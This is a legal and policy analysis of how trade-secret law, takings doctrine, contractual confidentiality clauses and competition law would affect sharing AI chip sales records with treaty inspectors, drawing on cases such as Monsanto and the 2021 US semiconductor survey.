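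Disclosure is legal if it is "authorized by law". According to the 1981 Justice Department opinion, that authority can be general, such as a subpoena, a request from a congressional committee, or a regulation if the underlying statute lets the agency waive confidentiality. In *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intragovernmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999), the department also approved a housing-finance regulator's plan to share company data with other federal financial regulators.

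A statute requiring the Commerce Department to give chip records to a named international body would clearly authorize the disclosure. A national-interest finding under section 4820 probably would too. An official who sent the records based only on a political understanding between the president and foreign leaders, without support from Congress, would be taking a risk.

The Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover the inspector, who isn't a federal employee. Other criminal law might apply if the inspector gave the records to a rival company's government, because stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign power is a federal crime (Congressional Research Service, *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, 2024). But treaties often give international inspectors immunity from prosecution, so the chipmaker would depend mainly on the treaty's secrecy rules.

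The company would also struggle to block the US official's disclosure in advance. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but can challenge a planned disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act. Export control is exempt from such challenges, so a chipmaker that disagreed with the Secretary's decision to share its export records might have to bring a constitutional claim instead.

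### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court case, a pesticide manufacturer argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had taken its health and safety data. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

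The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Congress had changed the pesticide statute twice, so the results differed by submission date, and each result has a rough equivalent for chip records.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the statute provided | Would disclosure be a taking? | Similar chip records |
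|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing on use or disclosure | No | Files that a company gave officials without any promise |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, in principle | Files that a company gave under an explicit promise of secrecy |
| From 1 October 1978 | Confidentiality within stated limits | No | Reports filed after notice that inspectors would see them |

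The justices disagreed about the earliest period. The majority thought the Trade Secrets Act gave Monsanto little assurance, since it punishes only unauthorised disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed in a separate opinion and would have treated publication of the oldest data as a taking.

Monsanto couldn't block the agency even for the middle period. The Environmental Law Reporter (1984) notes that the Court left companies free to claim compensation under the Tucker Act, which allows certain lawsuits for money against the federal government. Courts generally won't stop a disclosure in advance if the company can be compensated afterwards.

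The First Circuit's *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the better case for companies. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand by relative amount, and the state could publish the lists whenever this "could reduce risks to public health". The companies knew about this condition before submitting anything, but the court still struck down the disclosure requirement.

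The lead opinion found that the law was too loosely connected to its health purpose to justify destroying valuable secrets. It also found that the state had offered no substantial benefit in return, because the companies were only asking to sell a legal product (Tobacco Control Laws, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*, 2002). A second judge agreed with the result but thought a single factor was enough to establish a taking (Holland & Knight, 2004), and the third dissented. Because neither line of reasoning won a majority, the case is much weaker authority than *Monsanto*.

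The Supreme Court has since moved somewhat toward the tobacco companies' position. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that a farmer's wish to sell raisins didn't entitle the government to take part of the crop without payment. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides.

### Chipmakers with and without notice

Suppose that from January 2028 every new export licence for AI chips is issued on the condition that the quantity, model and consignee will go to inspectors. A chipmaker that accepts the licence is in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978, because it knows the condition and receives a valuable licence that the government could have refused. Its claim for compensation would be weak, as long as the condition was reasonably related to the treaty's purpose.

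The law is less certain for domestic sales. A company needs no licence to sell accelerators in Texas, so it could argue that, like the tobacco companies, it gets nothing in exchange for its data. The government could reply that advanced chips, like pesticides and unlike raisins, are dangerous enough to justify requiring disclosure as a condition of sale.

The government's better argument is that the inspector would keep the records secret, whereas Massachusetts could have published the tobacco recipes and destroyed their value. The tobacco companies did share brand-specific information with others under a guarantee of confidentiality, so limited sharing was evidently compatible with secrecy. If the treaty strictly required the inspector to keep the records secret, a court might well find that the chipmaker still had its property after the inspector had seen them.

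A chipmaker is in a stronger position with past records that it gave to officials under a promise of secrecy. But the promise in section 4820 has always had a national-interest exception, which a company applying for an export licence in 2023 could have read beforehand. The company could answer that nobody would have understood "national interest" to mean routine deliveries to foreign inspectors. A specific written assurance from the Commerce Department would help more, because it would resemble the guarantee Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978.

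Old invoices that never left a chipmaker's files don't clearly fall into any of the periods in Monsanto. The government made no promise about them, but the chipmaker didn't submit them in return for anything. Export rules required it to keep many of them for officials to examine, so it has little reason to expect privacy from the US government. It is unsettled whether it could expect privacy from an international body.

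Compensation would depend on the damage. If the inspector kept the file secret, the chipmaker might be unable to show any loss. If the price leaked and the designer had to take $1,000 off each chip in another order of 8,000, the designer would lose $8 million, though a court might not count all of that as the value of the property taken. Leaving prices out of the file would avoid this claim. It is unclear whether the United States would have to pay for a leak by an international body. Congress addressed that problem in its statute on the chemical weapons treaty.

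Trade secret law therefore doesn't ban governments from collecting chip records, but it does set a condition on sharing them, and governments may have to compensate the companies. Congress could meet most of the condition under US law by naming the international body as a recipient and specifying which fields it may see. Compensation is likely to be highest for records from before the treaty, which inspectors need because they document the millions of chips that companies have already sold.

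## Confidentiality clauses and the chipmakers' commercial interest

Chipmakers also promise their customers confidentiality by contract. These clauses usually allow disclosure that the law requires, so they rarely prevent a chipmaker from complying with a binding government order. They can easily keep a chipmaker from answering a voluntary request, though, and some chipmakers cited them in 2021 when the US government asked who their largest customers were.

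### What a typical clause contains

Few chip contracts are public, but US securities law requires companies to file some important ones with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually with sensitive passages blacked out. AMD's *Wafer Supply Agreement* (2009) covers chips that AMD ordered from its former factories, which had just become a separate foundry, later named GlobalFoundries. Cerebras' *Master Services Agreement* (2023) covers services that Cerebras, a designer of AI chips, provides to a US subsidiary of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The table compares the confidentiality clause in the Cerebras agreement with the one in the form of contract that AMD filed.

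| | AMD and its foundry | Cerebras and G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the information | Staff, affiliates, lawyers, auditors and agents, if bound to secrecy | Staff who work on the contract and need it |
| Exception | A "governmental order or decree or other legal requirement" | Disclosure "mandated" by applicable law |
| Notice to the other party | Promptly, before disclosure | Before disclosure if practical and lawful, otherwise straight afterwards if lawful |
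| Protective treatment | Help to keep the information secret, for example through a court order limiting its use | Consult on timing, manner and extent, and seek a written promise of secrecy from the recipient |
| Duration | Five years after disclosure or two years after the contract ends, whichever is later | No end date |

The Cerebras contract defines confidential information very broadly. It includes anything about the other party's business, customers or suppliers that comes up under the contract, as well as the contract's own terms. Cerebras' *Purchase Order (Commercial)*, another published document from its dealings with G42, shows the model of the AI system, but the quantity, which an inspector would need first, is blacked out.

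AMD could send an independent auditor to check whether the foundry had calculated its prices correctly. But the foundry didn't have to show anyone its terms with other customers, so AMD couldn't learn from an audit what a rival was paying.

A chipmaker that breaks a confidentiality clause may have more to fear from a court order or the loss of the contract than from damages. The AMD contract rules out claims for lost profits, which would probably make up most of the harm from a leak. G42 can ask a court to block a disclosure without proving special damage, and it can end its contract with Cerebras immediately if Cerebras commits a material breach.

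### Four requests for the same file

Suppose again that a designer's compliance officer has a file listing every shipment to state X, including the 8,000 accelerators. If the Commerce Department sends a subpoena, both exceptions apply, and the designer can hand over the file without breaching its contracts as long as it meets the conditions. Law Insider, a database of contract wording, lists a version from 30 supply agreements that allows a company to disclose only what the law requires. A designer with that clause would have to remove the prices if the subpoena covered only quantities.

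The duty to notify the customer is a bigger problem for an inspector. If the operator in state X is hiding chips, a notice from its supplier warns it that someone is checking. Cerebras doesn't have to give notice where that would be unlawful, so a subpoena with a valid secrecy order would prevent the warning. But a materials contract between GlobalFoundries and Soitec, a French supplier, requires written notice before any disclosure, even one required by law. A company bound by both that contract and a secrecy order would have to break one of them.

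A voluntary government survey doesn't fit either exception. The exception for legal requirements exists so that a contract doesn't force a company to break the law, but a chipmaker can decline a voluntary survey without penalty. If it chooses to reveal a customer's orders, it breaches the contract. This is true even if officials threaten to make the survey compulsory, because there is no legal requirement until they do. To answer without a breach, the chipmaker can ask each customer for written consent, or ask the agency for what lawyers call a friendly subpoena, which turns the request into an order that the company is willing to obey.

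Whether the designer can obey a foreign government's order without breaching the contract depends more on the clause's wording. AMD's exception doesn't specify whose orders count. The Cerebras contract's definition of applicable law explicitly includes the orders of regulators "anywhere in the world" that have authority over part of either company's business. If a clause recognised only the laws of one named country, the designer would breach it by obeying another country's order.

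A letter from an international inspector probably wouldn't qualify for the exception in the AMD clause, because it isn't a legal requirement until national law implements the treaty. The Cerebras clause, however, counts any "person" with supervisory authority, "whether under a statutory scheme or otherwise", as a regulator, and that could perhaps include an inspector with a treaty right to investigate chip sales. G42 could answer that a person who can't compel Cerebras has no authority over it. New contracts could avoid the dispute by naming the international body in the exception, though that wouldn't help with records under older contracts.

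The answers can change if another country's law governs the contract. An American court would be unlikely to award damages against a designer for obeying an American subpoena, but a foreign court might read "required by law" as meaning its own country's law, and might not excuse a breach just because US officials had demanded the disclosure.

In *X AG v A Bank* (1983), customers of an American bank's London branch asked the English High Court to stop the bank from giving their records to a US grand jury, which had subpoenaed them. English law governed the accounts, and the court kept a temporary injunction in place. A chip designer in the bank's position could face contempt proceedings in one country and an injunction in a second, and a blocking statute in the second country would make the conflict worse.

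### The 2021 semiconductor survey

The best evidence is about voluntary disclosure. In 2021 a worldwide chip shortage was idling car factories, and US officials couldn't work out where the chips were going. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked American and foreign companies to complete a questionnaire by 8 November, with 13 questions for sellers and 13 for buyers.

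Sellers had to estimate their annual sales from 2019 to 2021. For the products with the largest order backlogs, the bureau wanted the past month's sales, the top three customers and each one's share of sales. It also asked about inventories, expansion plans and how companies allocated chips when they couldn't supply every customer. Companies could mark answers as confidential to keep them out of the public file. Marking them didn't solve the contract problem, because a clause like AMD's forbids disclosure to the government as well as to the public.

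Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned from the start that the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel answers. SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) quotes TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, as saying in early October that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data". Three of TSMC's five largest customers were American, so its refusal protected American buyers as well as Asian ones. Later that month, TSMC repeated that it would "never" provide confidential client information, according to Caixin's *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information* (2021).

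Taiwan's economy ministry supported TSMC at first, saying on 2 October that the island's chipmakers wouldn't provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An investor also asked a Taiwanese district court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments. By the deadline, the ministry had decided to stay out of the matter. The minister, Wang Mei-hua, told reporters that the ministry wouldn't intervene in how companies answered and that knowing what they had submitted would be inappropriate for it, the Taipei Times reported.

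The South Korean government was more involved. In October, its trade and industry ministry expressed concern about the scope of the questions. On 7 November, the finance ministry said it had coordinated "the level and content" of the submissions with the United States, according to eeNews Analog. The carmakers Hyundai and Kia, which had received the questions for buyers, reportedly decided not to respond after consulting the government.

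Asia Business Daily reported that the Commerce Department had already agreed to accept sales figures grouped by industry, such as cars or mobile phones, in place of customers' names. The chipmakers' filings mostly followed that pattern.

| Company | What it withheld or obscured | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan, foundry) | All customer-specific information | Customers' confidentiality |
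| Samsung (South Korea, memory and foundry) | Customer information and inventory volumes | "Contractual obligations" |
| SK Hynix (South Korea, memory) | Some customer, sales and inventory details | Keeping its customers' trust |
| Tower Semiconductor (Israel, foundry) | Customers' names, backlog details, product attributes and the past month's sales | Non-disclosure agreements |
| ASE (Taiwan, chip packaging) | Most columns of the public form, with a separate data sheet that the public couldn't open | None reported |

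The companies' reasons come mainly from Bloomberg and from Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). Lee and Yang's *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (2021) describes ASE's form. ASE's blank columns don't prove that it refused to answer, since the hidden data sheet may have contained everything. The Korean filings are also in some doubt, because ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* reported that companies supplied most sensitive information, including customers' names, privately. Samsung itself said it had disclosed no customer information, and that is probably the better evidence for Samsung.

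Raimondo said on the day of the deadline that every major chipmaker had promised to comply, though complying evidently didn't mean answering every question. She hadn't yet seen the data, and she repeated her threat to use the Defense Production Act if the answers were poor.

The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reported a few months later that more than 150 companies had responded, including nearly every major chip producer. The department rated the quantity and quality of the information as high. Buyers' median demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019, and their median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. The main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity. The shortages were worst in a few types of chip, mostly made with older processes.

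None of these findings required a customer's name. Raimondo had also wanted to know "where are the chips going" and whether anyone was hoarding them, which is much closer to what an inspector would ask, but the published results don't answer those questions. The department said it was still talking to companies that hadn't responded or had given less detailed answers than their competitors, and that it believed it would get the information it needed.

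The survey is good evidence that chipmakers will voluntarily share aggregate production and inventory figures, and that a request alone is unlikely to get their customer lists. It is poor evidence of how they would respond to compulsion, because the government didn't carry out its threat and no company had to choose between protecting a customer's confidentiality and obeying a binding order. Samsung's explanation would no longer apply under a clause like AMD's, because an order would satisfy the exception. TSMC's "never" is also weaker than it sounds, because the company had every right to refuse. The US government now receives some foundry customers' names anyway, under the foundry reporting rule of January 2025.

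### The design file that a foundry may not analyse

Confidentiality clauses can also restrict what a company does with information it already has. The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided relying on design files in its January 2025 foundry rule, partly because contracts could stop foundries from analysing them. The bureau didn't name any such contracts or estimate how common they were.

The AMD contract shows how this could happen without any special ban. Each company may use the other's confidential information only as reasonably required to perform the contract. The foundry has to use the design file to make the chip, but performing the contract arguably doesn't require it to check whether the customer has lied about the chip's performance. The exception for legal requirements may not help, because it covers information that a company must disclose and doesn't mention analysis. A foundry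 could therefore be allowed to give officials the file under an order but be unsure whether it may examine the file itself.

The bureau noted that it can be hard to judge a chip's performance from its design, so permission to analyse the file would not have fully solved the problem. An inspector who wants to count chips doesn't need the file and could instead ask for the number of wafers the foundry processed and the number of working chips it shipped. However, the contract may also make these figures confidential.

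### What chipmakers and their customers fear

Customers have practical reasons to insist on secrecy. Under the AMD contract, AMD sent its foundry a monthly forecast of how many chips of each type it expected to need and which process they would use. A rival with those forecasts could learn which products AMD planned to expand before any announcement. Orders for AI accelerators similarly reveal plans to expand data centres, often long before construction is visible.

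Records of who received chips are especially sensitive during a shortage. In November 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (NVIDIA, 2025). A customer waiting for chips would like to know whether a competitor ordered later and received them sooner. If one had, the customer might demand better terms or accuse the vendor of favouritism. Secrecy here protects the vendor's freedom to choose whom to supply first, which is a less sympathetic reason than protecting the customer.

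Price leaks would hurt some chipmakers more than others. One of Lee and Yang's sources thought that if all the requested data leaked, it would be "really easy" for a client to choose one chipmaker over another. Memory makers had more to lose than foundries, according to a source, because one memory design goes into many devices. AI accelerators resemble memory because designers sell the same model to many customers, who could compare prices. A customer would learn less from the price a foundry charged someone else for a custom chip.

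The main worry can be which government receives the data. Kim Young-woo, an analyst at SK Securities, said that giving Chinese customers' information to the United States would raise "concerns of geopolitical risks", and some in China worried that Washington would use the information to sanction Chinese companies. Chinese customers could move to a vendor that shares less. TSMC is particularly exposed because it makes chips for competing companies, which have to trust it not to reveal their plans. A senior opposition politician in Taiwan asked whether TSMC would still be competitive if it gave the United States everything.

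Yet companies often announce the same deals themselves. In January 2026, OpenAI and Cerebras issued a joint statement about a multiyear deal for 750 megawatts of computing power. They didn't disclose the terms, although unnamed sources put the value at more than $10 billion (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026)). The companies were willing to name the customer, but they wanted to choose when to do so and to keep the price private.

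### What Nvidia already publishes

Nvidia also discloses its largest customers' shares of its revenue every quarter. US accounting rules require a company to report any customer that provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, but don't require it to name the customer. Fortune (2025) reported that "Customer A" provided 23 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025 and "Customer B" 16 percent. Nvidia's revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, so the two customers spent about $10.8 billion and $7.5 billion. A year earlier, the two largest customers, which may have been different companies, provided 14 and 11 percent.

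These disclosures are meant for investors who worry that Nvidia depends on too few buyers. They are almost useless for counting chips because they don't give models, quantities or destinations. They also cover direct customers, which include server builders and distributors, so Customer A may not operate any of the chips it bought.

The 10 percent threshold can also leave out very large customers now. NVIDIA reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, so a customer could spend $9.6 billion in three months without appearing on the list. That would buy about 300,000 chips at $31,000 each, the approximate price implied by the MIRI draft's figures for the H100. Newer chips cost more, so the real number would be lower, but still far above the 20,000 missing chips in state X.

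Nvidia's filings weaken the objection that disclosing customer information would hurt sales. Nvidia already publishes how much of its revenue comes from its biggest buyers, and its sales still doubled in a year. An inspector would want more detail than investors get, but would keep it secret.

### If every vendor had the same duty

The strongest argument for confidentiality clauses is that they make the records more accurate. A customer that trusts the chip designer has a reason to give honest forecasts and to order under its own name. If it expected its orders to reach a foreign government, it might buy through a reseller or a shell company. An inspector with the right to read the designer's invoices would then find less useful information in them.

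A law requiring every vendor to report the same fields would meet most of the other objections. Most confidentiality clauses allow disclosure required by law, so reporting wouldn't breach them. A customer couldn't avoid disclosure by switching from Nvidia to AMD, because AMD would file the same report. Chipmakers might prefer this to a voluntary system, in which the most cooperative company takes the greatest commercial risk. They also wouldn't have to ask hundreds of customers for consent, which those with something to hide would presumably refuse.

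However, the duty is uniform only among vendors that the law reaches. If a country with its own chip industry stayed out of the agreement, its vendors could advertise their secrecy. The customers most likely to switch would include those that inspectors most want to find. A shortage limits this risk, since buyers that need the fastest accelerators can't easily switch to a more secretive vendor, but this protection would weaken as alternatives improved.

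The same duty can also affect vendors differently, because a total without customer names reveals more when a vendor has few customers. Cerebras earned most of its 2023 revenue from G42, so G42's competitors could have used Cerebras's total to estimate what G42 was spending. Applying the same rule to every vendor would not protect G42 if the figures leaked.

A uniform duty would also not override every contract. A clause under foreign law could still expose a vendor to a claim abroad, and a rigid notice requirement could conflict with a secrecy order. The treaty could reduce these conflicts if each member state made such terms unenforceable against required reports, so that courts in all of them ruled the same way. Under clauses like the Cerebras one, the vendor would also have to seek a written secrecy promise from whoever received the file. An international body could prepare a standard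 promise in advance, but customers would want to know what happens if an inspector breaks it.

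## Competition law and the pooling of sales data

If every vendor files the same report, one office holds sales figures from competing companies. This raises few concerns under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, but it becomes a problem when the figures get back to the companies.

### Where the data goes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from coordinating in ways that restrict competition. When a regulation requires a chip designer to send its shipment list to the Commerce Department, the designer is not making an agreement with a rival, and the department is not a competitor. The antitrust risk is very low as long as officials keep the list confidential.

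The competition-law risk stays low if Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras report separately to the same office. But someone has to match the chip designers' invoices with the server builders' invoices to remove duplicates. If the companies did this among themselves, Dell and Super Micro would be comparing customer lists. An official could do the matching without showing either company the other's data.

The competition-law risk is highest when competitors can see the pooled data, whether in a shared database, through an industry association or in published totals. For example, a reseller that could search a chip registry by serial number might learn which data centres its rivals supply. Most published proposals include a registry, so it matters a lot who can search it.

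### How courts judge an exchange

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The Supreme Court found a violation even though they had not agreed to charge the same price. Eighteen companies supplied about 90 percent of the boxes from plants in the south-eastern United States, the boxes were interchangeable, and a company that knew a rival's price tended to match it rather than undercut it.

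*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) clarified that exchanging information isn't automatically illegal. Courts have to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and exchanging current prices is the most likely to harm competition. The plasterboard makers had phoned each other to verify competing offers, supposedly to comply with a law against price discrimination, but the Court didn't accept this as a general excuse. Chipmakers that compared their sales to support the treaty, when no law required it, could expect a similar ruling.

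In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of using salary surveys to hold down pay. The companies had involved a consultant in the exchange, which didn't protect them, and a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed. They were also acting as buyers (of labour), so the same reasoning could apply to cloud companies that share data about the chips they buy. The court's main factors translate to chip sales roughly as follows:

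| Factor | What raises the risk | Chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Current or future data | Last month's shipments are nearly current, and delivery forecasts are worse |
| Detail | Figures for particular companies or transactions | Consignees' names are riskier than national totals |
| Concentration | Few competitors | A few designers and large buyers account for much of the market |
| Public availability | Only the participants see the data | A private industry database is riskier than a public one |

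The last factor, whether the shared data is public, conflicts with trade secret law. The oil companies didn't share their surveys with employees, who might have used them to negotiate. Publishing chip sales would help customers bargain, but it would also reveal what chipmakers want to keep secret. Giving the detailed records only to inspectors avoids both the antitrust problem and the loss of secrecy.

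Accelerators from different designers aren't as interchangeable as cardboard boxes, partly because customers write software for a particular make. Servers built around the same Nvidia chip are much more alike. Pooling sales data might therefore harm competition more among server builders and resellers than among chip designers.

EU law is probably stricter. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company can break the law by disclosing information to a competitor, even if it receives none in return. Passing the information through a third party doesn't make the disclosure safe, and the guidelines set no fixed age at which data becomes harmless.

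Portuguese banks shared their lending terms and volumes with each other for more than a decade. In July 2024, the EU's Court of Justice told a Portuguese court that this exchange could be a restriction "by object", even without a wider cartel, if the information was confidential and strategic. The competition authority then wouldn't have to prove any effect on the market. The Court's clearest example of such information was a bank's intention to change its loan margins.

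A register of completed deliveries wouldn't reveal intentions of that kind, but a duty to report orders in advance could, because a rival who saw the reports would learn how many chips a vendor was about to deliver. Officials may need advance notices like Malaysia's to catch smugglers, but they have no reason to show the notices to other vendors.

### The missing US guidance

American companies used to have a rule of thumb for sharing data with competitors. In policy statements from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, described information exchanges in healthcare that they wouldn't normally challenge. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five contributors, none supplying more than 25 percent of the total, and it had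 to be impossible to identify any contributor's data. Other industries adopted the same conditions.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They said the guidelines no longer provided reliable guidance for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the guidelines had contained their own safety zones.

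The Justice Department and FTC (2026) acknowledged in a February 2026 request for public comments that the 2024 withdrawal had left industry without guidance. The FTC listed "information and data sharing" among the possible topics, but the request included no draft guidelines. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* (2026) urges the agencies not to be so prescriptive that they discourage useful collaboration. More prescriptive guidelines would arguably help a chip registry, since companies would know exactly what they could share.

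Enforcement has continued in the meantime. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes two Justice Department court filings in cases about a benchmarking service. In one case, plaintiffs allege that turkey producers exchanged confidential price data through the platform Agri Stats and used it to cut supply and raise prices. The department took no position on whether the producers had broken the law.

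The old conditions are still a sensible minimum for an industry database, but meeting them no longer gives companies the same assurance. A government's decision to publish totals under its own statute is different because it isn't an agreement between competitors. The totals could still weaken competition, even if nobody had broken the law.

### Two buyers and one published total

Suppose that state X publishes the number of accelerators delivered there in a quarter, which is 60,000. Two competing cloud companies bought all of them. Company A knows that it bought 35,000, so it can calculate company B's purchases:

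60,000 − 35,000 = 25,000

Company B can do the same subtraction and learn that A bought 35,000 chips. Each now knows how much computing power its rival has added, although the published figure includes no company names. Even if ten vendors sold the chips, each buyer could still work out the other's purchases from the total.

| What state X does | What A learns about B's purchases |
|---|---|
| Publishes the exact total immediately | 25,000 |
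| Publishes the exact total a year later | 25,000, but a year late |
| Publishes a range of 50,000 to 75,000 | Between 15,000 and 40,000 |
| Publishes only totals with at least five buyers, none above 25 percent | Nothing, because the total stays secret |

Delaying the release of data is less useful for chip counts than for prices. A discount may be out of date after a year, but an accelerator is probably still running, so a company would still learn something about a rival's present capacity from year-old counts.

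A range hides more but would be useless to an inspector. The unexplained gap in state X's declaration was 20,000 chips, which a range of 25,000 could easily hide. The inspector would need the exact figure in confidence, and the public could have the range.

A minimum number of contributors works only if it counts buyers as well as vendors and is combined with the limit on each buyer's share. If three small companies had bought 1,000 chips each, the total would be 63,000 and there would be five buyers. A could still subtract its own purchases and conclude that B had bought at most 28,000, which is close to the true figure. The 25 percent limit would block publication, because A's share is about 56 percent.

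Figures for overlapping periods can also reveal more than their publisher intended. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July 2026 list one direct customer that provided at least 10 percent of revenue. For the half-year, they list three, which provided 16, 15 and 13 percent. At least two of them must therefore have spent less than $9.6 billion in the second quarter but at least $22 billion over the six months. So those customers each spent more than $12 billion in the first quarter, which the July accounts don't state.

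No direct customer comes close to 25 percent of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, but revenue from a single country can be much more concentrated. One customer accounted for 16 percent of worldwide revenue in the July quarter, spending about $15.4 billion. Nvidia's accounts don't list the location of its headquarters, but if it were in Taiwan, the customer would provide 57 percent of the revenue that Nvidia attributes to Taiwanese customers. Inspectors could use cryptographic totals or an independent auditor to check a sum without seeing each company's figures, but if the sum were published, a customer could still subtract its own purchases to work out what the others bought in total.

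### When a government requires or approves the exchange

The simplest protection is a law that requires the exchange. Under the Court of Justice's *Ladbroke Racing* judgment (1997), EU competition rules don't apply to conduct that national law requires, if the law leaves companies no room to compete, but they do apply if the law merely encourages the conduct. American courts are reluctant to infer antitrust exceptions from federal statutes, and generally look for a clear conflict between the statute and antitrust law. A statute requiring each chipmaker to report quantities would protect the reports, but not a meeting at which the chipmakers discussed prices while working out how to fill in the form.

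In American courts, the foreign sovereign compulsion defence can protect a company that another government forced to act as it did, usually within that government's own territory. A federal court accepted the defence in *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970) because Venezuela had forbidden oil companies to supply the plaintiff. Permission or encouragement isn't enough, so a company that voluntarily joined a foreign sales database couldn't rely on the defence.

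Companies can take years to establish the defence that a government required their conduct. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting exports. The makers replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and China's commerce ministry supported them. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that American courts should respectfully consider a foreign government's account of its own law but don't have to accept it. In 2021, after the makers had lost a trial and faced a judgment of about $147 million, an appeals court ordered the case dismissed because the two countries' laws conflicted. A treaty that stated each company's duties precisely would leave less room for dispute about what the law required.

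Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that a less anticompetitive agreement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private lawsuits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 for the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

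Section 708 doesn't need periodic renewal by Congress, unlike the section 705 power to demand industry surveys, but each agreement made under it expires within five years unless the government renews it. The section can also provide a defence to a breach of contract claim if the breach results mainly from carrying out an agreement during an emergency. Its main weakness for chip verification is that companies can decline to join. It also has no effect on European or Chinese competition law, and officials would have to show that counting chips for an international agreement serves national defence.

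A statement from the agencies would be quicker but weaker, because it wouldn't prevent private plaintiffs from suing. Pillsbury mentions earlier statements favourable to certain pandemic collaborations and to sharing technical information about cyber threats, but sales volumes reveal a company's output, which is much more commercially sensitive than a description of a computer virus.

### Antitrust investigations of Nvidia

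Chipmakers might also worry that a government will use verification records against them. An inspector's file would show who received chips and when, even if it left out prices. That could help an antitrust investigator find out whether a vendor supplied its most loyal customers first during a shortage.

In September 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia gets Justice Department subpoena in escalating antitrust inquiry* cited unnamed sources who said the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia gave exclusive customers preferential supply and pricing. Nvidia said that it "wins on merit", and later denied having received a subpoena.

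The more recent reports mostly concern Nvidia's business deals. According to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*, the Justice Department is looking into whether Nvidia structured a December 2025 deal with Groq, another AI chip company, to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The article's unnamed sources said the department had formally demanded information and might impose a fine, but probably wouldn't undo the deal.

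In November 2026, the news site Semafor reported an antitrust investigation focused on Nvidia without saying what it covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. Two weeks later, The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) mentioned continuing antitrust reviews of Nvidia's deals. Both may refer to the Groq investigation. It is unclear whether the earlier inquiry into supply and pricing is still active, and none of the reports describes a Justice Department antitrust lawsuit against Nvidia.

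The Chinese case against Nvidia has gone further. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China approved the purchase on conditions that included fair treatment of Chinese customers. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated those conditions. According to Nvidia's August 2026 filing, US export controls had required it to offer degraded products in China, and the regulator considered this unfair discrimination. Nvidia could still face fines or restrictions on its business.

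China's preliminary finding treats obedience to US law as part of the violation, so relying on compulsion by a foreign government as a defence is risky. A worldwide list of chip models and consignees would let the Chinese regulator compare what customers in China received with what customers elsewhere received. But the regulator didn't need such a list for its preliminary finding, because export controls are public.

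In several countries, an inspector's file might add little to what antitrust officials can already get. Nvidia reports that American, Chinese, South Korean, British and EU competition regulators have asked it broad questions about its sales, supply allocation and agreements with customers. The file would be more valuable to a regulator that can't compel Nvidia to answer, or that wants to compare all vendors.

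### Limiting what governments may do with the records

Records collected for one purpose can easily be used for another. NDTV Profit cites a New York Times report that the Justice Department took over the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed and that it became a criminal case. According to The Korea Times, officials also used the Megaspeed and Super Micro investigations, in which Nvidia was a cooperating witness, to decide that they had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang himself. That result was favourable, but another company might hesitate to cooperate as fully.

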